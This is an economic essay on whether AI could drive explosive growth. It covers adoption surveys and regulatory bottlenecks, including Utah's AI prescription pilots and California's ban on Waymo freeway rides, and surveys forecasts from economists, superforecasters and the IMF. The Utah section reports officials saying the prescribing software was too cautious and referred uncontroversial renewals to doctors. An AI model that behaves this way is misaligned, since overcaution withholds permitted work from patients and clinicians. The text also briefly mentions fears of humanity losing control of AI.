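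The Census series does show rapid growth in AI use, from 17.3 percent of firms in November 2025 to 24.6 percent less than eleven months later. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys up to May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, so adoption has if anything run slightly ahead of what firms expected. If it kept rising at this pace, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release, whereas electric motors took 38 years from Edison's power stations to supply half of factory power.

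But that comparison overstates AI's progress, because the figure for electricity measures how much of the work the technology did, while the figure for AI counts any firm that used it at all in the past two weeks. There has been less progress in how heavily people use AI. Allen's figures show that the number of daily users grew by about a third in the year to November 2025, almost exactly as fast as the total number of users. Daily users made up 29 percent of the total at both the start and the end of that year, so more people were using AI, but the typical user was not using it more heavily.

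Some barriers to adoption fall quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor report that their use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The only barrier in that case was having to pick the model from a menu, whereas an insurer that wants to rebuild its claims department around AI has more to change.

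AI may also be able to help with that rebuilding by writing the software that connects it to a firm's old systems. The Federal Reserve already uses generative AI to translate old code, according to Barr's speech. The McKinsey survey in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 32 percent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. The share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Small organisations have the fewest engineers, so one would expect them to benefit most if AI were already making installation cheap. OpenAI has also sent its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

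Better software also doesn't remove every obstacle to adoption, such as disagreement over which manager gives up a budget. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF workshop that compared a slow and a fast path of adoption. Participants blamed delays largely on regulatory uncertainty, compliance costs, organisational inertia and lack of trust.

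The past would be a much worse guide if AI became what Barhoumi and colleagues call a "drop-in worker", able to take over a job the way a new employee would. A firm could then keep its existing organisation and fill posts with machines, which factory owners couldn't do with electric motors. Narayanan allows for something like this. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself, though he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The adoption surveys can't show whether such a change will come, because they describe how firms use current tools.

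Growth from AI may not require slow firms to change if new firms take their customers. A company founded around AI has no old routines to dismantle. The factory evidence suggests that this is an advantage, since the losses were concentrated among older businesses. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more, and Allen cites research showing that the number of AI-related businesses founded jumped in 2023.

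On the other hand, firms with 250 or more employees provide 56 percent of American jobs, and in the Census data they are the most likely to use AI. New firms would have to take a lot of business from companies that are adopting AI themselves, and none of these surveys measures how much output comes from firms built around AI. Competition is also weakest in the parts of the economy where Cowen expects the longest delays. A start-up can undercut a slow accounting firm, but it can't compete with a government tax office, and it needs a licence to run a hospital.

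## Whether regulation could hold growth back

Better technology doesn't remove a law that keeps AI out of a task. Domestic competition doesn't either, because the law also binds the rivals that could otherwise take customers from a firm that adopts AI slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu find this regulatory objection to explosive growth in 2021 comments by the economist Benjamin Jones and the AI researchers Ben Garfinkel and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its strength depends on what a rule restricts and how long governments can keep it in place.

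### How different rules act on growth

The strictest rules reserve a task for licensed people. For over a century, American laws have let only licensed medical professionals prescribe drugs (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Such a rule caps the gain from AI for as long as it stands, however capable AI becomes. Licensing also limits how many people may do the work. An accountant who loses a job to software can't start prescribing without years of medical training, so displaced workers do little to relieve the bottleneck.

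Requiring approval before AI systems can be used normally delays growth without slowing it. Suppose AI would make the economy grow by 20 percent a year, but regulators take two years to approve each system. Firms would use systems two years out of date, so output would be 31 percent lower than without the delay, but it would still grow by 20 percent a year. Approval can cap growth if officials must examine every system by hand and the number of systems grows faster than their staff, because the wait gets longer every year.

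Liability law makes firms pay for mistakes rather than forbidding anything. For example, if software saves a clinic $50 on each case it handles without a doctor, and a serious mistake costs $1 million in damages, the clinic gains only when the software averages less than one extra serious mistake per 20,000 cases compared with a doctor. Engineers may eventually meet that standard, so liability mostly delays automation. But it caps the gains if courts or insurers require a human signature no matter how good the software's record becomes.

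Limits on building data centres, power stations and transmission lines can lower the growth rate of the whole economy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of full automation, output grows only as fast as investors can add machine workers and other capital. If permits limit the growth of computing capacity to 10 percent a year and technology doesn't improve, the number of machine workers can grow by only 10 percent a year, however much investors are willing to spend. Better chips and software loosen the limit by letting each data centre do more work. Companies can also build elsewhere, and participants in the IMF workshop that Barhoumi and colleagues describe expected capital to move to countries with clear rules and reliable energy.

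Governments could also restrict AI development itself. Erdil and Besiroglu consider limits on training runs beyond about 10^27 operations, which need so much hardware that inspectors could probably enforce the limit for some time. But a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. They cite estimates from computer vision that the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a result that needed 10^28 operations when the limit was set would need only 10^27 after two and a half to four and a half years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor ever smaller computers, so a limit is more likely to delay AI than to stop it.

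### If the law reserves a fifth of spending for people

Suppose the law reserves for people tasks that make up a fifth of spending, and machines become infinitely productive at everything else. If the amount of reserved work stays the same, the weak-link formula gives output of 5^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the case where all the displaced labour and capital move into the reserved tasks. Those tasks then receive five times as much labour and capital, which raises output by another factor of five.

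| σ | Output if nobody can move into reserved work | Output if everything displaced moves into it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 0.7 | 43 times | 214 times |

If the rule requires a licence that takes years to earn, the middle column gives the better estimate of the ceiling. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would reach that ceiling in under three years at σ = 0.3 and in about six years at σ = 0.5. After that, it would grow only as fast as people got better at the reserved tasks.

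A fifth of spending is a somewhat high estimate for the work that current American law reserves for licensed workers. About a quarter of workers need a government licence, and pay makes up 60 percent of spending, so licensed workers would account for 15 percent of spending if they earned average wages. They earn more than average, but the law reserves only part of their work for people with a licence.

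The wording of the rule matters as much as the size of the reserved share. If people are allowed to use AI for the reserved work and it lets them do three times as much, every figure in the table triples. A law that requires a doctor to sign each prescription holds growth back far less than one that requires a doctor to write it, as long as the doctor can sign quickly.

The example also shows who gains from such a rule. Suppose output of the unreserved tasks rises tenfold instead of infinitely, with σ at 0.5. Total output rises 3.6-fold. It would have risen tenfold without the rule, so repeal would nearly triple the size of the economy. With the rule in place, the reserved tasks take 71 percent of all spending, up from 20 percent, and the people who do them earn almost 13 times as much as before if nobody else may join them. People who expect regulation to hold emphasise these workers' gains,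 while people who expect it to give way emphasise the gains from repeal.

### Why the rules might hold

A costly rule can survive if its costs are spread across many people and its benefits go to a few. Imagine one that costs each of 340 million Americans $10 a year and brings $100,000 a year to each of 34,000 people in a protected occupation. Few people would write to a legislator about $10, but the 34,000 would have good reason to pay for lobbyists. Participants in the IMF workshop expected something similar with AI. In the slower of their two scenarios, licensing requirements, unions and political protection keep older workers in their jobs, and younger workers bear more of the displacement.

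Protected workers may also be right about the risks. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history has often changed, so a drug that was safe before may no longer be. Blood thinners, for instance, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Whether a rule protects patients or incomes makes no difference to a growth forecast, but a rule that protects both will have more defenders.

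Regulators have their own reason to be cautious, because the public can see who is harmed when an agency approves a system too early but not who misses out when approval comes too late. Erdil and Besiroglu think restrictions become more plausible if AI systems fail in large, visible ways that frighten people into action. Barhoumi and colleagues add that resistance could be stronger in rich countries, where more workers are in jobs that AI can affect.

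Weak links favour the opponents of automation, because they need to win in only one essential field while its supporters need to win in all of them. If an economy had ten essential reserved tasks, and each had a 90 percent chance of opening to machines within 20 years, the chance that all ten would open is only 35 percent. (This assumes that the decisions are independent. A successful example in one field would probably make the others easier.)

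### Why the rules might give way

Erdil and Besiroglu argue mainly that AI able to replace most human labour would be worth far more than any technology governments have restricted in recent times. It could raise output by several orders of magnitude, which would give legislators a strong reason to repeal restrictions and everyone else a strong reason to evade them. It could also bring a decisive military advantage, so governments would find it hard to trust one another to hold back.

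Even a small country could undo a restriction that the rest of the world obeyed. Suppose a country with 5 percent of world output lets AI do everything and grows by 30 percent a year, while the rest grow by 3 percent. After 13 years it produces more than all the others combined. The example exaggerates how easily one country could grow this fast alone, because it would need chips, machines and raw materials that others might refuse to sell. But its neighbours would see how much growth they were giving up long before the 13 years had passed.

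Lightly regulated industries can also automate first, as in the IMF workshop's slower scenario. This raises output early but doesn't remove the cap, because the heavily regulated industries remain weak links. A lightly regulated state or country is more likely to weaken the rules elsewhere, because it can automate the tasks those rules reserve for people and others can see the results.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is "unlikely" (a 10 to 33 percent chance) to block explosive growth. They expect AI rules to be more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped new countries from getting weapons, than like the regulation of nuclear energy. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than generate nuclear power, nine compared with about thirty, but those nine include the United States, China and India and produce more than half of the world's output. If AI spread only to those nine,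 most of the world economy could still grow explosively.

The comparison with weapons is imperfect, however, because military rivalry pushes governments to develop AI but not necessarily to let it practise medicine or decide court cases. A government could run the world's best models in its laboratories and armed forces and still reserve a fifth of civilian spending for work done by people. Erdil and Besiroglu mention laws that bar unsupervised AI from courtrooms and hospitals as a possible artificial bottleneck, but their argument about falling training costs applies mainly to restrictions on development. Inspectors can check whether a hospital employs doctors without monitoring every computer in the country, because hospitals have known addresses, licences and insurers.

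They also reply that output could still grow enormously if some tasks were reserved for people. Even in a case they regard as pessimistic, with a quarter of tasks left to people and σ at one third, output rises eightfold, which would be explosive growth if it happened within a decade. That figure assumes that displaced workers and capital can all move into the remaining tasks. If licences keep them out, output only doubles under the same formula.

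If AI is less valuable than the models suggest, they add, governments will give up less by restricting it. Regulation is therefore most likely to stay in place if growth would have been moderate anyway, so it may do less on its own to slow growth than it appears to. Erdil and Besiroglu leave open how a technology's value affects how long governments can delay it.

### Nuclear power, modified crops and licences

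Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that regulation stopped, though regulation was only one of several causes of the halt in the United States. American regulators approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. Two of the reactors they approved in 2012, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost around $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. France, by contrast, raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from less than a tenth in the early 1970s to about three-quarters by 1990. In the United States, growth in electricity demand also slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

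The halt did little damage to growth. Americans spend roughly 2 percent of GDP on electricity, so by Hulten's theorem even halving its price would have raised output by only about 1 percent. Nuclear energy was also not a weak link, because coal and gas plants supplied the power that nuclear plants would have.

Farmers began growing genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and the European Union has restricted them for almost as long. More than 90 percent of the maize, soybeans and cotton grown in the United States is now genetically modified. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim reviewed 147 studies and found that the technology had raised yields by 22 percent on average. Farming makes up only 1 to 2 percent of a rich economy, so a gain of that size is worth less than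 half a percent of GDP. Europe also gets some of the benefit by importing modified soybeans to feed its livestock.

The share of American workers who needed a state occupational licence rose from about 5 percent in the early 1950s to about a quarter by 2008, according to a 2015 White House report. The report also found that stricter licensing usually raised prices, by 3 to 16 percent. If licensed work accounts for 15 percent of spending, that costs customers at most 2.4 percent of what they spend, and much of the money goes to the licence holders instead of being lost. Growth per person stayed near 2 percent a year throughout, partly because licensed workers could still adopt new tools. A rule that banned the tools themselves could slow growth more.

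As an example of rules that failed, Erdil and Besiroglu cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology from other countries during the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers often got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans as futile. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals. But England never tried to stop its own mills from using the machines, so the case is weak evidence about whether a government can restrict a technology at home.

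Ride-hailing is a closer parallel to a licensed task. In New York, only cabs with one of about 13,600 permits, called medallions, could pick up passengers who hailed them in most of Manhattan. The owners were well organised, and a medallion sold for more than $1 million in 2014. Uber and other companies avoided the medallion rule by operating under the looser rules for cars booked in advance. The medallion rule remained in force, but in 2018 some medallions sold for under $200,000. AI companies could avoid restrictions in the same way wherever the law protects a job title or a procedure instead of the result that customers want.

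Where regulation lasted for decades, it reduced economic output by a few percent at most. This fits the argument that larger economic gains are harder to refuse, but it doesn't test that argument, because hardly any past technology could have raised output tenfold.

Immigration law comes closer to a test, and it supports the view that rules can last even when removing them would greatly raise output. In 2011 the economist Michael Clemens reviewed estimates that removing all barriers to migration would raise world output by 50 to 150 percent, yet rich countries have kept strict barriers for about a century. Most of the gain would go to the migrants, who can't vote in the countries they want to enter. AI could benefit voters more directly. But if most of the income went to the owners of machines, many voters would have just as little reason to give up the rules that protect their jobs.

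### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah is testing whether a state can let AI do a task reserved for people. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily adjust how a rule applies to an AI product. Each adjustment requires an agreement that includes the agency regulating the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January 2026 the two agencies signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions.

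The software may renew prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of doctor review. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews every renewal soon after it reaches the pharmacy. In phase three, doctors check only a random sample.

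Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter in April asking for the programme's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement. The state refused the next day, pointing out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

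The organised groups that stood to lose from the chatbot have therefore failed to stop it, at least for now, but the gain so far is small. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. In July, Perrone found that doctors were still reviewing every refill, so the chatbot saved them some time at best. The company expected to end these reviews soon. The head of the AI office said that the software had been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

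Utah went further in October by adding three pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, more refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages for the acne service, which Nolla Health offers from $4.99 a month.

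| Stage | Patients | Routine reviews per prescription | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Two doctors, before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| Two | Up to 500 | One doctor, afterwards | 8 weeks |
| Three | Not stated | One in ten prescriptions | Not stated |

Between the first and last stages, the number of routine reviews per prescription falls by a factor of 20, from 2 to 0.1. In the weak-link formula, this has almost the same effect as making doctors 20 times as productive at this task. The true factor is smaller because doctors will still review every case that involves a side effect or that the software refers to them. To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The rule could loosen within three months, compared with decades in the historical cases, but only for low-risk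 acne treatment in one state.

Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and the law firm Hooper Lundy lists similar schemes in Arizona and Delaware. The federal Food and Drug Administration could still intervene, because it is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think that includes Doctronic. The agency has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach under the current administration, but a later administration could reverse this.

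### California's ban on driverless freeway rides

A case in California shows how quickly a permission can disappear. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, tested its cars on the state's freeways for years before it began offering public rides there in November 2025. In May 2026, several cars drove into stretches closed for construction, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides. It began to resume them in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

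In November three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and one appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, effective 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction site incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. To return to freeways, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

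KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction is temporary and ends once Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. The first halt lasted about two months, and the second will last as long as the engineering takes. But repeated halts can slow growth more than their length suggests, because investors will hesitate to buy thousands of cars that a regulator can take off the freeway at a day's notice.

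Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in every other market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although no other state had ordered a ban. The strictest regulator influenced what happened everywhere, even though competition between states is supposed to weaken strict rules. This happened because the same software drives all the cars, so a fault found in one state affects the others too.

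### Turning waivers into law

A temporary waiver suspends the restriction that reserves a task for humans but doesn't remove it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lasts only a year, which is too short for a company to safely build a national business on. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to formally license AI medical services, which would remove the restriction.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. In a forecast of growth over the next decade, a ten-year waiver would have almost the same effect as repeal. But the act would not affect state licensing laws, which reserve most medical work for people.

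These bills also suggest that those who gain from automation are organised, as well as those who lose from it. Many of the state bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The institute's health policy director attributes resistance to medical AI mainly to economic fears among doctors and other health workers. Companies that expect to profit from automation can also pay for lobbyists, and they stand to gain more from opening a reserved task to automation as that task becomes more expensive.

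## What economists, superforecasters and the IMF expect

A growth model shows what follows from its assumptions, but a forecaster also has to judge how likely those assumptions are, how much of AI's ability firms will use, and what legislators will allow. In a survey published in March 2026, Karger and colleagues asked several hundred people to forecast US growth, taking all of this into account. The typical forecast in every group was far below explosive growth, even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most work by 2030. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also describe modest effects on global growth.

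### Who answered the survey

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample has 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers at American think tanks and similar organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of 2050.

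Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Karger and colleagues checked the answers for contradictions and let respondents revise them. But only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to the underrepresented groups, which barely changed the results. Only two of the 69 economists who responded came from the list of famous economists.

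The main results group AI company employees with policy researchers as "AI experts", so the AI experts' forecasts below do not come from the AI industry alone.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

Respondents gave one forecast based on everything they believed, and others that assumed a particular level of AI progress. The table shows some of the markers for each scenario and the average probability each group assigned to it.

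| Scenario | Software | Robots | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 38% | 45% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people; taxis drive anywhere people can | 47% | 46% | 42% |
| Rapid | Surpasses all freelance software engineers | Assist in any home or factory | 14% | 16% | 13% |

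In the rapid scenario, AI also surpasses paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and finishes years of research in months or days.

According to the instructions, the scenarios describe what AI is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it, and regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Each respondent's growth forecast under rapid progress therefore includes a guess about how much these obstacles will delay AI's use.

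By December 2026, AI appeared to have met the rapid scenario's research marker in mathematics, but not its software or robot markers. Retraction Watch reported in October that an unreleased OpenAI model had written 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Google DeepMind said the same month that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of its code changes, according to Decrypt. Robots are further behind, because even the moderate scenario's taxis, which can drive anywhere people can, don't exist yet. Waymo's driverless taxis serve only certain areas and have repeatedly driven into freeway construction closures.

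### Growth forecasts by group

The table gives the median forecast for annual GDP growth, in percent. The brackets show the typical respondent's 80 percent range, meaning they saw a one in ten chance of growth below it and the same chance of growth above it.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall forecast | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
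| Economists | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5 (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5 (1.2 to 4.4) | 3.7 (2.2 to 6.5) | 3.0 (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3 (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.5 (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| General public | 2.4 (1.0 to 3.9) | 3.5 (2.0 to 6.0) | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.5 (2.5 to 7.1) |

Karger and colleagues' growth figures for 2030 and 2050 are averages over the five years before each date. The 2030 forecast is a poor test of what very capable AI would do, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, a year after the growth period ends, and two of the five years are almost over. The IMF puts US growth at 2.1 percent in 2025 and 2.3 percent in 2026, so growth would have to be about 4 percent a year from 2027 to 2029 for the five-year average to reach the economists' 3.3 percent.

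The overall forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than most official and private forecasts, though it may look like a forecast of no change. Eight of the nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues list for the late 2020s are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the two for the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Official forecasters expect growth to slow as the population ages. Economists who expect 2.5 percent in the 2040s must think that something, presumably AI, will add about a percentage point to annual growth by then.

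In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists expect GDP to grow 3.5 percent a year, less than the 4.1 percent average of the American postwar boom from 1951 to 1973. The workforce was growing fast then, whereas in this scenario the economists expect the proportion of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attribute only part of that fall to ageing. They expect output per hour to grow 4 percent a year, half a point faster than GDP.

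The AI experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For 2045–2049 under rapid progress, a quarter of them forecast growth of 10 percent or more, and another quarter forecast 3.1 percent or less. The middle half of the economists forecast between 3 and 4.5 percent. Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent is similar to those of the most optimistic AI experts, although he expects such growth much sooner.

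### The reasons respondents gave

Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to the slow, uneven spread of new technology, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Karger and colleagues also report many mentions of trade wars, ageing populations, falling immigration and political instability, which could offset gains from AI. Other answers were about how long it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Some economists doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

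Regulation is not among the most common themes in its own right. The economists mention it as one cause of delay among several. One wrote that "regulatory hurdles will slow progress down" after saying that power plants and robots need to be built first. This suggests that few of the economists see regulation as the main limit on growth, though counting themes in written answers is a crude way to measure how much weight people give them.

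Superforecasters relied most on the historical growth rate. This is usually a good habit, but it works here only if AI is not an exception, which is the point in dispute. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have encouraged this reliance by displaying past growth prominently next to the questions.

Rapid progress also made respondents more worried about disaster. Some economists mentioned war, social collapse or humanity losing control of AI, any of which could cut growth to zero or below. This is one reason the economists' range for the 2040s widens to between 1 and 7 percent. The respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else.

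### What the respondents disagree about

Tom Cunningham's 2025 compendium collects growth forecasts ranging from Acemoglu's to those of the AI industry. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that forecasters expect different AI rather than different effects from the same AI.

Karger and colleagues tested this claim by fitting a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooling the distributions, and calculating how much of the total variance, a standard measure of spread, came from each of four sources. The table gives the results for economists' forecasts of GDP growth.

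| Source of the spread | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between people about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between people about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects therefore contributes more than 50 times as much to the spread as disagreement about AI's progress. Most of the spread, however, comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts.

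The last row is so small because the growth forecasts differ little between scenarios. In the pooled answers, growth in the late 2020s is only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise. An economist who gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance therefore expects 0.2 percentage points more growth than one who gives it 10 percent.

The method would give the opposite result if people thought AI progress had a larger effect on growth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of 2 to 2.4 percent. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress counts for more than three times as much here as disagreement about its effects.

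Two other findings support this. Growth forecasts are only slightly higher among economists who think rapid progress is more likely than the median economist does. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate panel that answers a survey every month, took a shorter version of the questions in February 2026. Its economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but their overall growth forecast for the late 2020s was still 2.5 percent.

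The panel's forecasts for 2045–2049 under rapid progress are also similar to those in the main survey. Its median forecast is 4 percent for economists, 6 percent for AI experts, 5.5 percent for computer scientists and 3.4 percent for superforecasters. The panel consists of different people from the main survey, so these small differences don't show that anyone changed their mind.

The variance result is weaker for the 2040s than for the 2020s. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so a forecast for 2045–2049 also depends on how the respondent thinks AI will develop over the following 15 to 20 years. The method counts any disagreement about AI progress in those years as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues also note that two people may imagine different AI when they read the same scenario. They think this matters little, because respondents who departed from the text mostly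 did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

Cunningham's findings and the survey's may also both be accurate, but for different groups of people. Cunningham compared published forecasts, including some from people who expect AI to do nearly all work within a few years. Karger and colleagues say their sample may not include the most extreme views of this kind.

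### The IMF's estimates for the world economy

In its January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update*, the IMF estimated that faster adoption of AI could raise global growth above its forecasts by up to 0.3 percentage points in 2026 and by 0.1 to 0.8 points a year in the medium term, depending on how quickly adoption proceeds and how well countries prepare for it. The IMF adds that the gains could reach the whole economy only if governments ease shortages of electricity and other inputs and help workers change jobs.

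An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would be hard to notice, since it would add only about 1 percent to output over ten years. An extra 0.8 points would add about 8 percent and raise world growth from a little over 3 percent a year to about 4. The 0.8-point figure, the top of the IMF's range, is similar to the highest ten-year estimate for the United States using Acemoglu's method, although the IMF's figure covers the whole world.

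The IMF also considers what would happen if AI disappointed investors. In a scenario from its October 2025 outlook, a moderate fall in AI share prices, as part of a general tightening of financial conditions, cuts global growth by 0.4 percentage points in 2026. That possible loss is slightly larger than the possible gain for the same year.

So far, AI has affected the IMF's forecasts mostly through companies' spending to build it. Technology spending, not all of it on AI, added about 0.3 percentage points to annualised US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody ever finds a good use for it, so this growth, which ends when investment stops rising, is not evidence that AI makes workers more productive.

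The IMF's October 2026 forecasts still show growth in line with the past. It expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, and the US economy by 2.3 percent in both years (Xinhua, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). The AI investment boom is roughly offsetting the damage from war in the Middle East. The IMF assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). The table of contents of its October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) lists only one economic scenario, which concerns commodity and bond markets.

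In an earlier IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues simulate how ten years of high or low productivity growth from AI would affect different countries. They find that rich countries benefit most because more of their work is exposed to AI and they are better prepared to use it. The growth effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Their model accounts for how prepared each country is, but Barhoumi and colleagues note that it does not explicitly include institutional and organisational frictions.

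### The same AI with more or less friction

The IMF workshop in December 2025 came close to isolating the effect of friction. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts discussed two scenarios with the same AI but different speeds of adoption. In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years, as the heads of leading AI companies predict, and can do most mental and physical tasks by the early 2030s.

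In the scenario that Barhoumi and colleagues call "baseline diffusion", many countries restrict AI and protect existing jobs. Occupational licences and rules that require costly human supervision slow change in services, while safety standards limit the use of robots in factories, mines and construction. In 2027 the returns on AI disappoint investors, and firms that borrowed to build data centres get into financial trouble.

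In "runaway diffusion", there are few rules, and AI agents help spread the technology. Human workers become optional even in jobs that deal with customers. Robots build more robots, and some firms have no employees at all.

Participants expected AI to raise output over five years in both scenarios, and by more in runaway diffusion. But Barhoumi and colleagues give no growth figure for either, so the exercise can't show how much the friction reduces growth. Even with figures, it would be hard to isolate the effect of regulation, because the baseline also includes public hostility to AI, a lack of skills and the investors' disappointment in 2027. The name "baseline" is also misleading, because the scenario assumes much faster progress in AI than the IMF's actual forecasts do.

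Participants in the workshop's economic sessions concluded that the share of tasks automated is likely to matter more for growth than productivity gains within individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti's history of automation since 1950 supports this conclusion, though it has the weaknesses described earlier.

Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu presented a model that divides the economy into work people can do remotely and work that needs their physical presence. AI takes over the remote work, displaced workers move into the physical jobs, and output eventually levels off. Barhoumi and colleagues infer that explosive growth is unlikely without a major structural change. But in both of the workshop's scenarios AI can also do physical work, which would be such a change.

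### Comparing the estimates

The table collects these figures. For the survey, it shows how much higher the median growth forecast is under rapid progress than under slow progress. The World Bank's scenario comes from *How much will AI affect global growth?* (June 2026), which lists Aghion and Bunel among its sources and stresses how uncertain AI's effect is.

| Source | Region | Horizon | Condition | Effect on growth |
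|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | United States | 2025–2029 | Rapid instead of slow AI progress | Economists 1.3 points a year, AI experts 1.4, superforecasters 1.5 |
| Karger and colleagues | United States | 2045–2049 | Rapid instead of slow AI progress | Economists 1.5 points a year, superforecasters 1.8, AI experts 2.7 |
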